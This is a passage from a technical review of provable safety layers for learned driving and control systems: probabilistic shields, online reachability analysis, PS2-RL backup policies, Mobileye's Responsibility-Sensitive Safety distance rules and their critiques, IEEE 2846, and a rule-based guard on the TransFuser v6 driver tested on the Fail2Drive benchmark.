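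Suppose the car is at A and the agent proposes to go. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done at B. If it blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it allows the action, it has to allow the same action at B for the same reason, which lets through the policy that always crashes. Heck and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every permitted probability strictly between 0 and 1.

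A shield that guarantees the car stays within the limit must therefore block some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield uses the worst case for every path the car did not take. It keeps the car within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than the strict shield. They also built shields that start strict, record behaviour and gradually permit more of it, checking each addition against the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow. These shields stay safe only if they are updated between runs, because updating after every step can let an unsafe policy through.

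Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the shield the missing information. Their agent has a risk budget y, which is the probability of a violation still allowed. With each action it also proposes a budget v(s′) for every state that might follow. The shield accepts the proposal only if

Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y

and each v(s′) is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. In the example, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows which junction it will reach. It can assign 1 to A and 0 to B, or the reverse, but assigning 1 to both would give an average of 1, which exceeds 0.5. The budget also prevents the accumulation in Bouton and colleagues' design, because each risk the agent takes reduces what remains. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts stays within the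 limit and, under mild conditions, that the shield can accept every safe policy. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which concerns shields that receive no such plan from the agent.

### A driving agent checked by reachability analysis

All of these shields need a finite list of states, and Bouton and colleagues already had to split up a problem with two other road users. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff avoid the list by calculating what is safe while the car drives. Their method, developed at the Technical University of Munich, also replaces probabilities with sets. It calculates where another vehicle could be, without estimating how likely its driver is to change lanes.

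The network proposes a new plan every 0.4 seconds, each covering two seconds of acceleration and steering. The safety layer does the following for each plan:

1. It calculates every other vehicle's reachable set for the next two seconds.
2. It calculates where the car itself could go and removes every position that another vehicle might occupy.
3. It works out which states at the end of the two seconds would leave the car safe indefinitely. In these states, the car has room to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes fully, and a lane change leaves enough room for the vehicle behind.
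4. It searches for the trajectory closest to the network's proposal that stays in the free area and ends in one of those safe states.

If the search fails, the car continues along the last trajectory that passed the check. That trajectory ends in a safe state, so the car always has a fail-safe manoeuvre as long as the assumptions hold.

The safety guarantee depends on assumptions about other drivers. Wang and Althoff allow other vehicles to accelerate at up to 11.5 m/s² in any direction. After two seconds, a vehicle could then be as much as 23 metres from where it would have been at constant speed, so with this assumption alone, a car could never safely drive beside another one. Wang and Althoff therefore also assume that other drivers obey traffic rules: they do not reverse, they use only permitted lanes, they exceed the speed limit by no more than 20 percent, and they do not cut in without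 leaving a safe distance. The resulting property, which they call legal safety, means that the car never causes a collision, although it may still be in one.

Wang and Althoff tested the method on the highD dataset, which contains drone recordings of 16.5 hours of traffic at six locations on German motorways. They converted the recordings into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds each and replaced one vehicle in each scenario with the automated car. They trained on 70 percent of the scenarios and tested on the rest.

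First, they replaced the network with random actions to test the layer by itself. The car caused no collisions and never left the road. But in 16.5 percent of the scenarios the layer found no safe longitudinal motion from the starting position, and in 11.5 percent another vehicle caused a collision. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths and cannot react to the car, which probably explains many of these collisions.

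Wang and Althoff excluded the scenarios with no safe start in the direction of travel and trained an agent on the remaining 2,352. With the safety layer, the agent caused no collisions and never left the road during training. Without it, an agent using the same vehicle model crashed or left the road in almost every run for the first third of its training. The protected agent also learned much faster, because its runs did not keep ending in crashes.

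The check took an average of 473 milliseconds on a server, which was too slow because the car needed a new plan every 400 milliseconds. Predicting the other vehicles took 185 milliseconds of that time. Wang and Althoff expect to shorten the check by removing the Python parts of the program. The guarantee also depends on accurate positions for the other vehicles. The experiments allowed for errors of 0.1 metres in the car's own position but took the surrounding traffic from the recordings, so they did not test whether a car's sensors would detect every vehicle.

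### PS2-RL and the learned backup policy

Wang and Althoff could write down which final states are safe because stopping distances on a road follow a known formula. No such formula exists for many other machines, and computing the safe set on a grid becomes impractical with more than a few variables. The PS2-RL method, which Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) present in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, never computes the whole set. It starts from a small base set in which a simple controller is provably safe. It then counts a state as safe if a backup policy can bring the machine from that state into the base set within a fixed time T without violating a constraint.

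For the car approaching a wall, the base set could be the states where the car has stopped short of the wall. The backup policy is to brake at 6 m/s². To decide whether a state is safe, a program simulates the braking. If T is 2 seconds, no state with a speed above 12 m/s can qualify, because the car would still be moving after 2 seconds. If T is 2.5 seconds, a car at 15 m/s qualifies if it is at least 18.75 metres from the wall. A weaker backup that brakes at 3 m/s² would need 37.5 metres and 5 seconds to stop from the same speed.

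The backup policy therefore determines how large the safe set is, but nobody has to prove in advance that the backup works, because a poor one just fails more of the simulations. This allows Yun and colleagues to use a neural network as the backup and train it by RL. The reward for a training run is βᴺ if the machine reaches the base set after N steps, with β slightly below 1, and zero if it violates a constraint first. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.61 for arriving after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100, so the network learns to recover quickly.

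A second network then learns the actual task. At each step, the safety layer simulates the backup from the current state and calculates how a small change in the action would shift the simulated path. This turns the safety condition into a set of linear inequalities on the action u, and the layer executes the permitted action closest to the network's proposal π(x):

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over all u that satisfy the inequalities.

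The solution is differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a change in the network's weights would affect the action the machine actually takes. The network learns to perform well with the corrections in place. Yun and colleagues prove that the combined policy is safe whatever the task network proposes, provided the machine starts in the safe set. They also prove that, even with the correction step, a sufficiently flexible network can approximate any policy that satisfies the inequalities.

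PS2-RL was tested in simulation on two tasks in which the desired path deliberately leaves the safe area. In the first, a simplified vehicle called a unicycle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the second, a quadrotor with a 10-variable state flies a vertical loop that reaches a height of 3.5 metres under a 3-metre ceiling. Each method was trained 10 times, and each resulting policy was run 1,000 times. The errors are typical distances from the desired path.

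| Method | Unicycle: safe runs | Sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| RL with a high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| RL with a limit on expected violations (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| RL with a hand-designed barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
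| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL with a learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The last two rows show the value of the learned backup. For the quadrotor, it could recover from 84 percent of the relevant states, against 60 percent for the hand-designed one, and from about twice as many of the states near the ceiling, so the task network could fly closer to the limit. The high-penalty agent also had no violations with the unicycle, but nothing in its training guaranteed this, and on the harder task the same approach led to a few violations of up to 4 millimetres.

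Yun and colleagues also removed the safety layer from the quadrotor after training, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 percent to zero. The task network had learned to rely on the layer's corrections, as one would expect when training does not penalize interventions. When they instead trained the network without the layer and added it afterwards, every run was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger than when the network was trained with it. Training with the layer thus improves performance, but only the layer itself provides the safety.

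The computation is fast enough for control, taking 0.62 milliseconds per decision for the quadrotor on a graphics processor. But in simulation, the machines behaved exactly as the layer's model predicted, and the ceilings and lane edges did not move. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware or with constraints derived from sensor data.

### How much engineers must know in advance

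The safety theorem for PS2-RL requires an exact model of the dynamics. Yun and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. Suppose, for example, that engineers have measured a car's braking at every speed up to 15 m/s and know nothing else about it. The measurements are consistent with a car that brakes equally well at 20 m/s and with one whose brakes fail above 15 m/s, so no proof based only on data from lower speeds, however much there is, can cover a car travelling at 20 m/s.

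Engineers therefore need some prior knowledge, but they may need much less than an exact model. They could assume, for example, that braking deceleration changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, which is called a Lipschitz condition. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² at every speed up to 15 m/s, it must brake at no less than 5 m/s² between 15 and 20 m/s. It therefore stops from 20 m/s within 36.3 metres, compared with 33.3 metres if it braked at 6 m/s² at all speeds. The assumption extends the proof to speeds that nobody has tested, but requires allowing 3 metres of extra stopping distance.

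Wang and Althoff's layer similarly relies on a limit on the model's error. It uses a simplified model of the car whose reachable set is meant to contain everything the real car can do. The proof holds as long as the model's errors stay within that set. That condition is empirical, and Wang and Althoff say engineers should check it against recordings of the real vehicle.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also apply their shield to an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown. They sample each action many times, calculate a range that contains each probability with high confidence, and require the shield to be safe for the worst values in those ranges. This guarantees, with a confidence of 95 percent in the experiments, that the risk of a violation is below the chosen limit. A shield based only on the best estimates often broke the limit when there were few samples. The shield built for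 the worst values met the limit, but at first it allowed little useful behaviour, and in one version of a Pacman game the smallest samples were not enough to build it.

Samples cannot show that an event is impossible. If an action leads to no crash in 20,000 samples, the true probability of a crash could still be about 1 in 5,400 at the 95 percent confidence level. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that engineers know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition. If that minimum is 1 in 1,000, then 20,000 samples will almost certainly reveal every transition. This assumption is reasonable for a game, but there is no obvious minimum on a road, because some dangerous events are rarer than any figure an engineer could justify.

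Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, tested a safety layer that relies mostly on a learned model. They trained five neural networks to predict a machine's motion, starting with 8,000 samples from a weak but safe controller, which is less than three minutes of data at 50 samples per second. The layer accepted a plan only if all five networks predicted that it would be safe. On four simulated tasks, this caused far fewer violations than most other RL methods, but did not eliminate them. Adding a basic physical model with parameters that were 20 percent wrong reduced violations by about another factor of ten. Violations fell to zero for a pendulum and almost to zero for a drone, but not for a pole balancing on a cart.

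Their safety argument assumes that the five networks' predictions capture the machine's true motion. Gronauer and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, because the networks are reliable only where they have data. The experiment supports a weaker form of Yun and colleagues' position. Even an inaccurate physics model helps a great deal, but it gives a proof only if engineers can say how inaccurate it might be.

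### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The same issue divides researchers who want proofs about AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and may include probabilities and explicit uncertainty. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check. PS2-RL has the same structure on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model and a 3-metre ceiling as the specification.

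Critics doubt that the approach can extend much further. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, they say, a prover would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often unobtainable. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the function of about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown, and that modelling its effects would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

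Supporters answer that sceptics have underestimated formal methods before, and that AI will soon make these methods much less laborious. They expect AI systems to translate requirements into formal language and to produce software and hardware together with proofs of correctness. They also argue that more capable attackers will make such proofs necessary.

The critics' biological examples matter less for driving. A car's safety layer needs only an upper bound on how far a pedestrian could move in, say, two seconds, not an exact prediction of what the pedestrian will do. Such a bound is much easier to justify than a complete simulation, but if it is wide enough to be certain, the car can hardly move. Wang and Althoff had to add traffic rules to tighten the bounds, which can then fail when drivers break those rules, as they sometimes do.

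AI has already reduced the work needed to prove theorems. By late 2026, AI systems were writing research-level mathematical proofs, many of them in a form that a program such as Lean can check line by line. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. Engineers could use these systems to find safe sets for new vehicles or to prove that a backup controller works. They could also use them to prove that the software in designs like PS2-RL matches the theorem, since the theorem describes exact mathematics but the software has rounding errors. Few projects attempt this because it has traditionally taken so much expert labour.

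A proof that takes less effort to produce still depends on the same model and property. Lean cannot check whether the assumed braking is right for a wet road, or whether the sensors have missed a truck. Engineers have to find such errors by comparing the model with real roads, vehicles and sensors. They also have to decide whether the proved property is the one passengers and other road users need.

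## Distance rules that can be proved: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Wang and Althoff's safety layer left a car no room to move until they assumed that other drivers obey traffic rules. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, starts from such rules. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known rule set proposed for a layer beneath a learned planner. RSS sets minimum distances to other road users and specifies what a car must do when a distance becomes too short.

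### Why a larger crash penalty does not help

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua came to RSS through reinforcement learning. Their 2016 paper, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examines how large the penalty for a crash must be to make crashes extremely rare. Suppose an ordinary run earns a reward between −1 and 1, and a run with a crash earns −r. If crashes happen with probability p, they lower the expected reward by pr. To outweigh the extra reward from reckless overtaking, r must be much larger than 1/p. For a crash probability of one in a billion, the penalty must be well over a billion.

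Such a penalty makes training unworkable, because the variance of the reward R grows with it:

Var(R) ≈ pr².

With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10⁹, the variance is about a billion, compared with at most 1 for runs without a crash. Engineers would need about a billion simulated runs to estimate the average reward to within 1, which is half the range of rewards in crash-free runs. On average, one of those billion runs would contain a crash. The usual way to reduce the variance is to subtract a baseline from each reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

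They therefore split the policy in two. A learned part chooses "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or stay clear of its path. A planner without learning then finds the short path that best fits these desires while obeying hard constraints, such as staying on the road. They tried the design on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some must cross to the other side. They call this test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software, and they give no crash figures.

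One of the hard constraints kept the car away from the predicted paths of other vehicles, so it worked only if the predictions were right. RSS instead assumes limits on what other road users may do.

### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with two cars in a single lane. The front car, travelling at speed v_f, may suddenly brake, but no harder than B. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time, after which it brakes at b or harder until it stops. The smallest gap that rules out a collision is

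d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers during the response time at its current speed | 10.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance because it is still accelerating | 0.4 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from the speed it has reached, 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
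| v_f²/(2B), subtracted | Distance the front car covers while braking | −25.0 m |

The required gap is 43.2 m. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough to determine it, because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

The required gap depends heavily on how hard the rear car brakes. If engineers can rely on 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 m and the required gap to 23.9 m.

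The guarantee no longer holds if the car cannot brake as hard as the formula assumes. Suppose the car keeps a gap of 43.2 m, but the road surface beneath it limits its braking to 3 m/s², so it needs 62.4 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at 10.75 m/s (39 km/h), despite having followed every rule. The danger comes from the difference in grip between the two cars. If neither could brake harder than 3 m/s², a gap of 21 m would be enough.

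### The proper response and the proof

RSS treats a situation as dangerous once the gap is smaller than d. The car must then make the "proper response". During the response time, it must not accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. A safety layer uses the proper response as its backup policy and does not restrict the learned planner the rest of the time.

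The proof is an induction like the one for the Simplex architecture, with a safe gap in place of the safe set. As long as the gap stays safe, there is no collision. If the gap shrinks to d, the car begins its proper response, and d is defined to be just long enough for that response to prevent a collision. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car cannot hit a car ahead that never reverses, and it sets off again only when the gap is safe.

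*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats this proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It proves that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions and are optimal. It also compiles the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, to compare it with simulated cars and trace any counterexample back to the model.

On a road with several lanes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance, derived in the same way. Two cars side by side are too close lengthwise, but this is dangerous only if they are also too close sideways. A car's response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a neighbour drifts too close, both cars must stop moving towards each other. If the car gets too close to the one in front, it must brake. Where two routes cross, one has priority, but a car with a green light must still brake, if it has room, for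 a car stuck in the junction.

Each car checks these rules separately against every other road user and obeys the strictest limit. In Bouton and colleagues' junction, separate checks could conflict, because avoiding the car could require accelerating while avoiding the pedestrian required braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to exclude such conflicts. For instance, their rules do not require a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind, since it might also have to brake for the car in front.

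### Not causing a crash

No rule for a single car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. If one swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go. The only way to avoid such positions is to stay off any road with more than two lanes, which they compare to staying in the parking lot. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this argument and notes that reachable-set methods also leave out behaviour for which another driver would be solely responsible.

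RSS therefore aims at a weaker property, like Wang and Althoff's legal safety: the car never causes a crash. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns "reasonable" into numbers, such as the hardest braking a driver must expect from the car ahead.

The mathematics shows that a car that always makes the proper response will not hit the car in front, provided the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than B. It also shows that no collisions occur if every road user follows all the rules. The broader claim that an RSS car never causes a crash rests partly on a definition, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a road user responsible for a crash if that road user failed to make the proper response. By that definition, a car that always makes the proper response is never responsible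 for a crash, even if its occupants are hurt.

This meaning of safety can differ from what a passenger would want. Suppose a car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and a driver following too closely hits the car. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible as long as the car braked no harder than B. The car is also not responsible under RSS if a pedestrian crosses against a red light when the car is too close to stop.

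RSS includes some protection against other people's mistakes. If another car fails to respond properly, the RSS car must take evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash. It plans this manoeuvre by assuming that the other car will keep its current acceleration. Because this is a prediction, the manoeuvre is not guaranteed to work.

### Who chooses the numbers

The proof holds for any values of ρ, a, b and B, but its usefulness depends on whether those values match real driving. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines this question. Koopman is a safety engineer, and Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye and funded the study. The paper notes that most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some probably can, for example if the owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. In the example above, if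 the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 5 m shorter and the rear car hits it at 6.3 m/s.

Engineers could set B very high, but the required gap then approaches 68 m, the distance needed if the front car stops instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and reply that regulators should set reasonable values. That would settle which assumptions a driver may make, and so who is to blame when one fails, but a front car with better brakes could still stop sooner than assumed.

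Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder than the front car, because it compares only their stopping positions. Take two cars at 20 m/s, with the rear car braking at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula gives a negative distance, so any gap counts as safe. But the rear car gains 2.4 m on the front car before its stronger braking makes their speeds equal, so they collide if the initial gap is smaller than that. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that b is less than B. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for the moment when the speeds are equal, and require the larger of the two distances.

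### Friction and slopes

Even a car's own braking is hard to know in advance. With friction coefficient μ, a car going down a slope of angle θ can brake at no more than

g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

A car that can brake at 4 m/s² on a level road can brake at only about 3 m/s² on a 10 percent descent with the same surface, the value that broke the guarantee in the example. Koopman and colleagues list other causes of weaker braking, including overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres and bends, where steering uses up part of the grip. Grip can also differ between two cars on the same road. The front car may brake on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

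The gap between two cars was calculated for a range of braking abilities, with both travelling at 25 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 0.3 g.

| Rear car can brake at | Gap if the front car brakes at 0.7 to 1 g | Gap if the front car may exceed 1 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 g | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m | 131.9 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g (ice) | 695.3 m | 727.2 m |

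A car that always assumed the road might be icy would have to stay more than 700 m behind the car ahead, even on a dry summer day.

Mobileye answered in 2017 that the values could change with road conditions such as rain, ice or snow. Koopman and colleagues developed this idea by dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as "dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph", and calculating the worst-case gap for each. The proof then holds within a category, but safety still depends on whether the car has chosen the right one. The car can switch categories early, for instance by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather. This makes the rules much more practical, but a car that fails to notice a patch of ice still applies the wrong formula.

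### Errors in perception

The formula takes the distance and both speeds as given. If the sensors report the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is actually 18 m/s, the front car will stop in 4.75 m less than expected, and the calculated gap will be too short by that amount. If the sensors miss the car completely, RSS does nothing. Koopman and colleagues add that filtering cannot eliminate the problem, because a run of bad measurements always has some small probability.

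Mobileye replies that perception and driving decisions need different kinds of evidence. Whether a car is ahead is a matter of fact, so engineers can compare the system's output with recordings and measure how often it is wrong. Mobileye runs two perception subsystems, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar, so that an object goes undetected only if both miss it. If each failed in one hour out of 32,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated in 2017 that validating such a design would take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But the calculation depends heavily on independence, and an unfamiliar object in thick fog could cause both subsystems to fail at once.

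Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) acknowledges that perception mistakes and faulty hardware, which the proof does not cover, could still cause crashes even if every car followed RSS. A system that fails in one dangerous situation out of 100 would be unacceptable in a driverless car, but the paper argues that in driver assistance, where a person remains responsible, it could eliminate roughly 99 percent of crashes.

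Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Scene Narration* that RSS and similar methods check physical quantities such as distance and speed, and are not designed to detect when a driving model has misunderstood a direction.

### Hidden road users

Even perfect sensors can't see a child behind a parked van. A car that allowed for someone in every hidden space would hardly move, as happens with a strict shield. RSS instead lets the car assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds, with limits that depend on the place and on who has priority. If a child runs out faster than the assumed limit, the guarantee does not apply.

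Mobileye defends this as a choice society already makes. On a residential street lined with parked cars, nobody drives slowly enough to stop for a child who appears at full speed on an electric bike. The company wants regulators to define the acceptable risk explicitly. Koopman and colleagues would let the car's caution vary with the evidence. For example, it would slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow.

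A vehicle ahead can also hide an obstacle. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s, and the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. Even braking at 10 m/s², the following car needs 45 m to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it impractical to require such a gap at all times, since drivers on busy motorways often keep much less. RSS lets the following car assume that the car ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption fails, the following car may hit the stationary vehicle, and the researchers concede that nobody is then clearly responsible.

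### Traffic flow

Large gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. With cars 5 m long travelling at 20 m/s, a gap of 43.2 m allows about 1,500 cars per lane per hour, while 23.9 m allows about 2,500. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) judges the original RSS too inefficient and proposes a modified version for junctions without traffic lights, in which the vehicles communicate to decide which goes first. The paper reports a better balance between safety and efficiency in simulations.

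*Vision Zero*, by Mobileye's researchers, presents RSS as compatible with normal traffic throughput. Their 2017 paper explains part of the reasoning: an automated car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively, so regulators could allow it a shorter response time and a higher value of b. As the example shows, raising b from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the gap. But the guarantee then fails on any surface where the car cannot brake at 6 m/s², so raising b to maintain throughput makes the objection about friction more serious.

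### IEEE 2846

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, adopted the part of this approach that concerns assumptions. Its working group was originally called "Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making". IEEE (2022) published the resulting standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In June, IEEE (2022) reported that Weast had chaired the group for more than two years and that Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo had taken over as acting chair.

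The standard lists, for a set of traffic scenarios, the kinds of behaviour by other road users that developers must at least consider in a safety model. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user. RSS is one model that can use such a list, and developers are free to use others. IEEE's working group states that errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard also does not set the numbers for assumptions about this behaviour, which Mobileye wanted regulators to fix. A separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes how developers can find and justify these values.

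### How Mobileye uses the rules now

Mobileye still presents RSS as the basis of its driving decisions. Under its published safety method, the company tries to make perception failures as rare as possible and leaves the acceptable rate to regulators, but its target for driving decisions is zero crashes caused by the car. The planner above the rules involves a great deal of learning. In a recent investor document, Mobileye describes simulators that can provide a billion hours of training overnight for its driving policy. This division between learning and rules is close to the one Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2016. Mobileye has published no proof, however, that its production software implements the rules correctly.

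Mobileye no longer treats the RSS rules as sufficient evidence of safety. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements. The whole system must fail no more often than human drivers do, and it must avoid unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement is statistical and covers everything the RSS proof leaves out, including perception and hardware.

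According to Mobileye (2026), the certification body TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing how the company organises safety in development, testing and deployment, and in March 2026 recommended Mobileye's safety management system as meeting the European Union's requirements for automated vehicles. Such an audit examines how the company manages risk, but does not verify the distance formula or the software that applies it.

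The assumptions will matter more when nobody is at the wheel to correct a mistake. In its results for 2025, Mobileye said it was working towards removing safety drivers from 2026, as Volkswagen prepared robotaxi services in six cities by the end of 2027. Mobileye also plans its own service, with about 100 vehicles in a large American city in 2027, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*. Other researchers have also adopted the distance rule. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit the throttle and brake commands of an already trained end-to-end driver.

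## One learned driver tested with and without a rule-based guard

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues fitted the distance rule to an end-to-end driver called TransFuser v6. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained TransFuser v6 in the CARLA simulator by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's driving. The expert was a rule-based program that read other road users' positions and speeds directly from the simulator, while the network has only cameras, lidar and radar. Even so, the network set a record of 95 points out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a widely used set of short CARLA routes.

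In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues compared TransFuser v6 with and without a safety layer of five explicit rules, which they call a guard. They kept the network's weights fixed. Unlike Wang and Althoff's agent and the PS2-RL agent, TransFuser v6 had not been trained with a safety layer in place.

### From the scene to an allowed command

The network outputs two numbers, and the safety layer checks both before they reach the vehicle. The first, u, is the throttle minus the brake and runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The second, s, is the steering command and also runs from −1 to 1.

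The layer needs a description of the scene to check them. Guan and colleagues point out that many end-to-end drivers still produce readable intermediate outputs. The layer takes four signals from TransFuser v6: a list of detected objects, a labelled overhead map of the scene, radar readings of distance and speed, and the path the network plans to follow. Each rule turns these signals into one limit.

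| Rule | Limits | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the planned path | u | Blocks the throttle, then requires braking if the gap becomes too short |
| Speed limit | u | Reduces the throttle and, if necessary, brakes mildly |
| Red light | u | Brakes the car if it is going too fast to stop at the line |
| Pedestrian | u | Makes the car yield early to anyone in, or about to enter, the area ahead |
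| Steering at speed | s | Narrows the steering range as speed rises |

The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a limit. If the stop line is d metres away and the car can brake at a, the highest speed from which it can still stop is v_stop = √(2ad). At speed v, the rule then requires

u ≤ (v_stop − v)/c,

where the constant c converts a difference in speed into a pedal command. Suppose a is 4 m/s², c is 5 m/s and the car is travelling at 10 m/s. At 20 m from the line, v_stop is 12.6 m/s, so the car may use up to 53 percent throttle. At 10 m, v_stop is 8.9 m/s and the limit is −0.21, so the car has to brake lightly.

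The obstacle rule considers only obstacles in a corridor around the planned path, because a fixed zone in front of the car would include parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on a bend. The corridor narrows when the path swings out around an obstacle, so that the layer doesn't block the manoeuvre. Within the corridor, the rule separately checks objects that the network has detected by camera and anything solid that the radar picks up. It calculates a limit for each using a distance formula based on RSS, and applies the stricter one.

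Like the layer in PS2-RL, this one then picks the allowed command closest to the network's proposal. Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so the layer can adjust them separately. It lowers u to the strictest limit if u exceeds it, and trims s if needed. If the network proposes u = 0.6 and s = 0.1 while the speed rule allows u to be at most 0.4 and the red-light rule at most −0.21, the car receives u = −0.21 and s = 0.1. The layer can therefore slow the car or reduce its steering, but it can't speed the car up or plan another route.

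### Matched pairs of routes

Researchers often test CARLA drivers on the same kinds of scenes they used for training, so a high score may reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure this, with 100 pairs of short routes that average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses CARLA's standard objects and the other introduces something unfamiliar, such as animals in place of pedestrians or hay bales blocking the whole road. In one of the 17 scenario types, a wall across the road usually carries a full-size photograph of a road. Some changes, such as traffic cones in a neighbouring lane, should not affect the driving.

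Seven learned drivers succeeded on average 22.8 percent less often on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. The four strongest scored around 100 on the familiar versions of the wall routes and zero on the unfamiliar versions. The unfamiliar routes are solvable, since a rule-based program with access to the simulator's data successfully completed 95.3 percent of them.

The benchmark's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, give the factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a static object. The success rate is the share of routes completed without a penalised infraction. The harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate is closer to the lower of the two.

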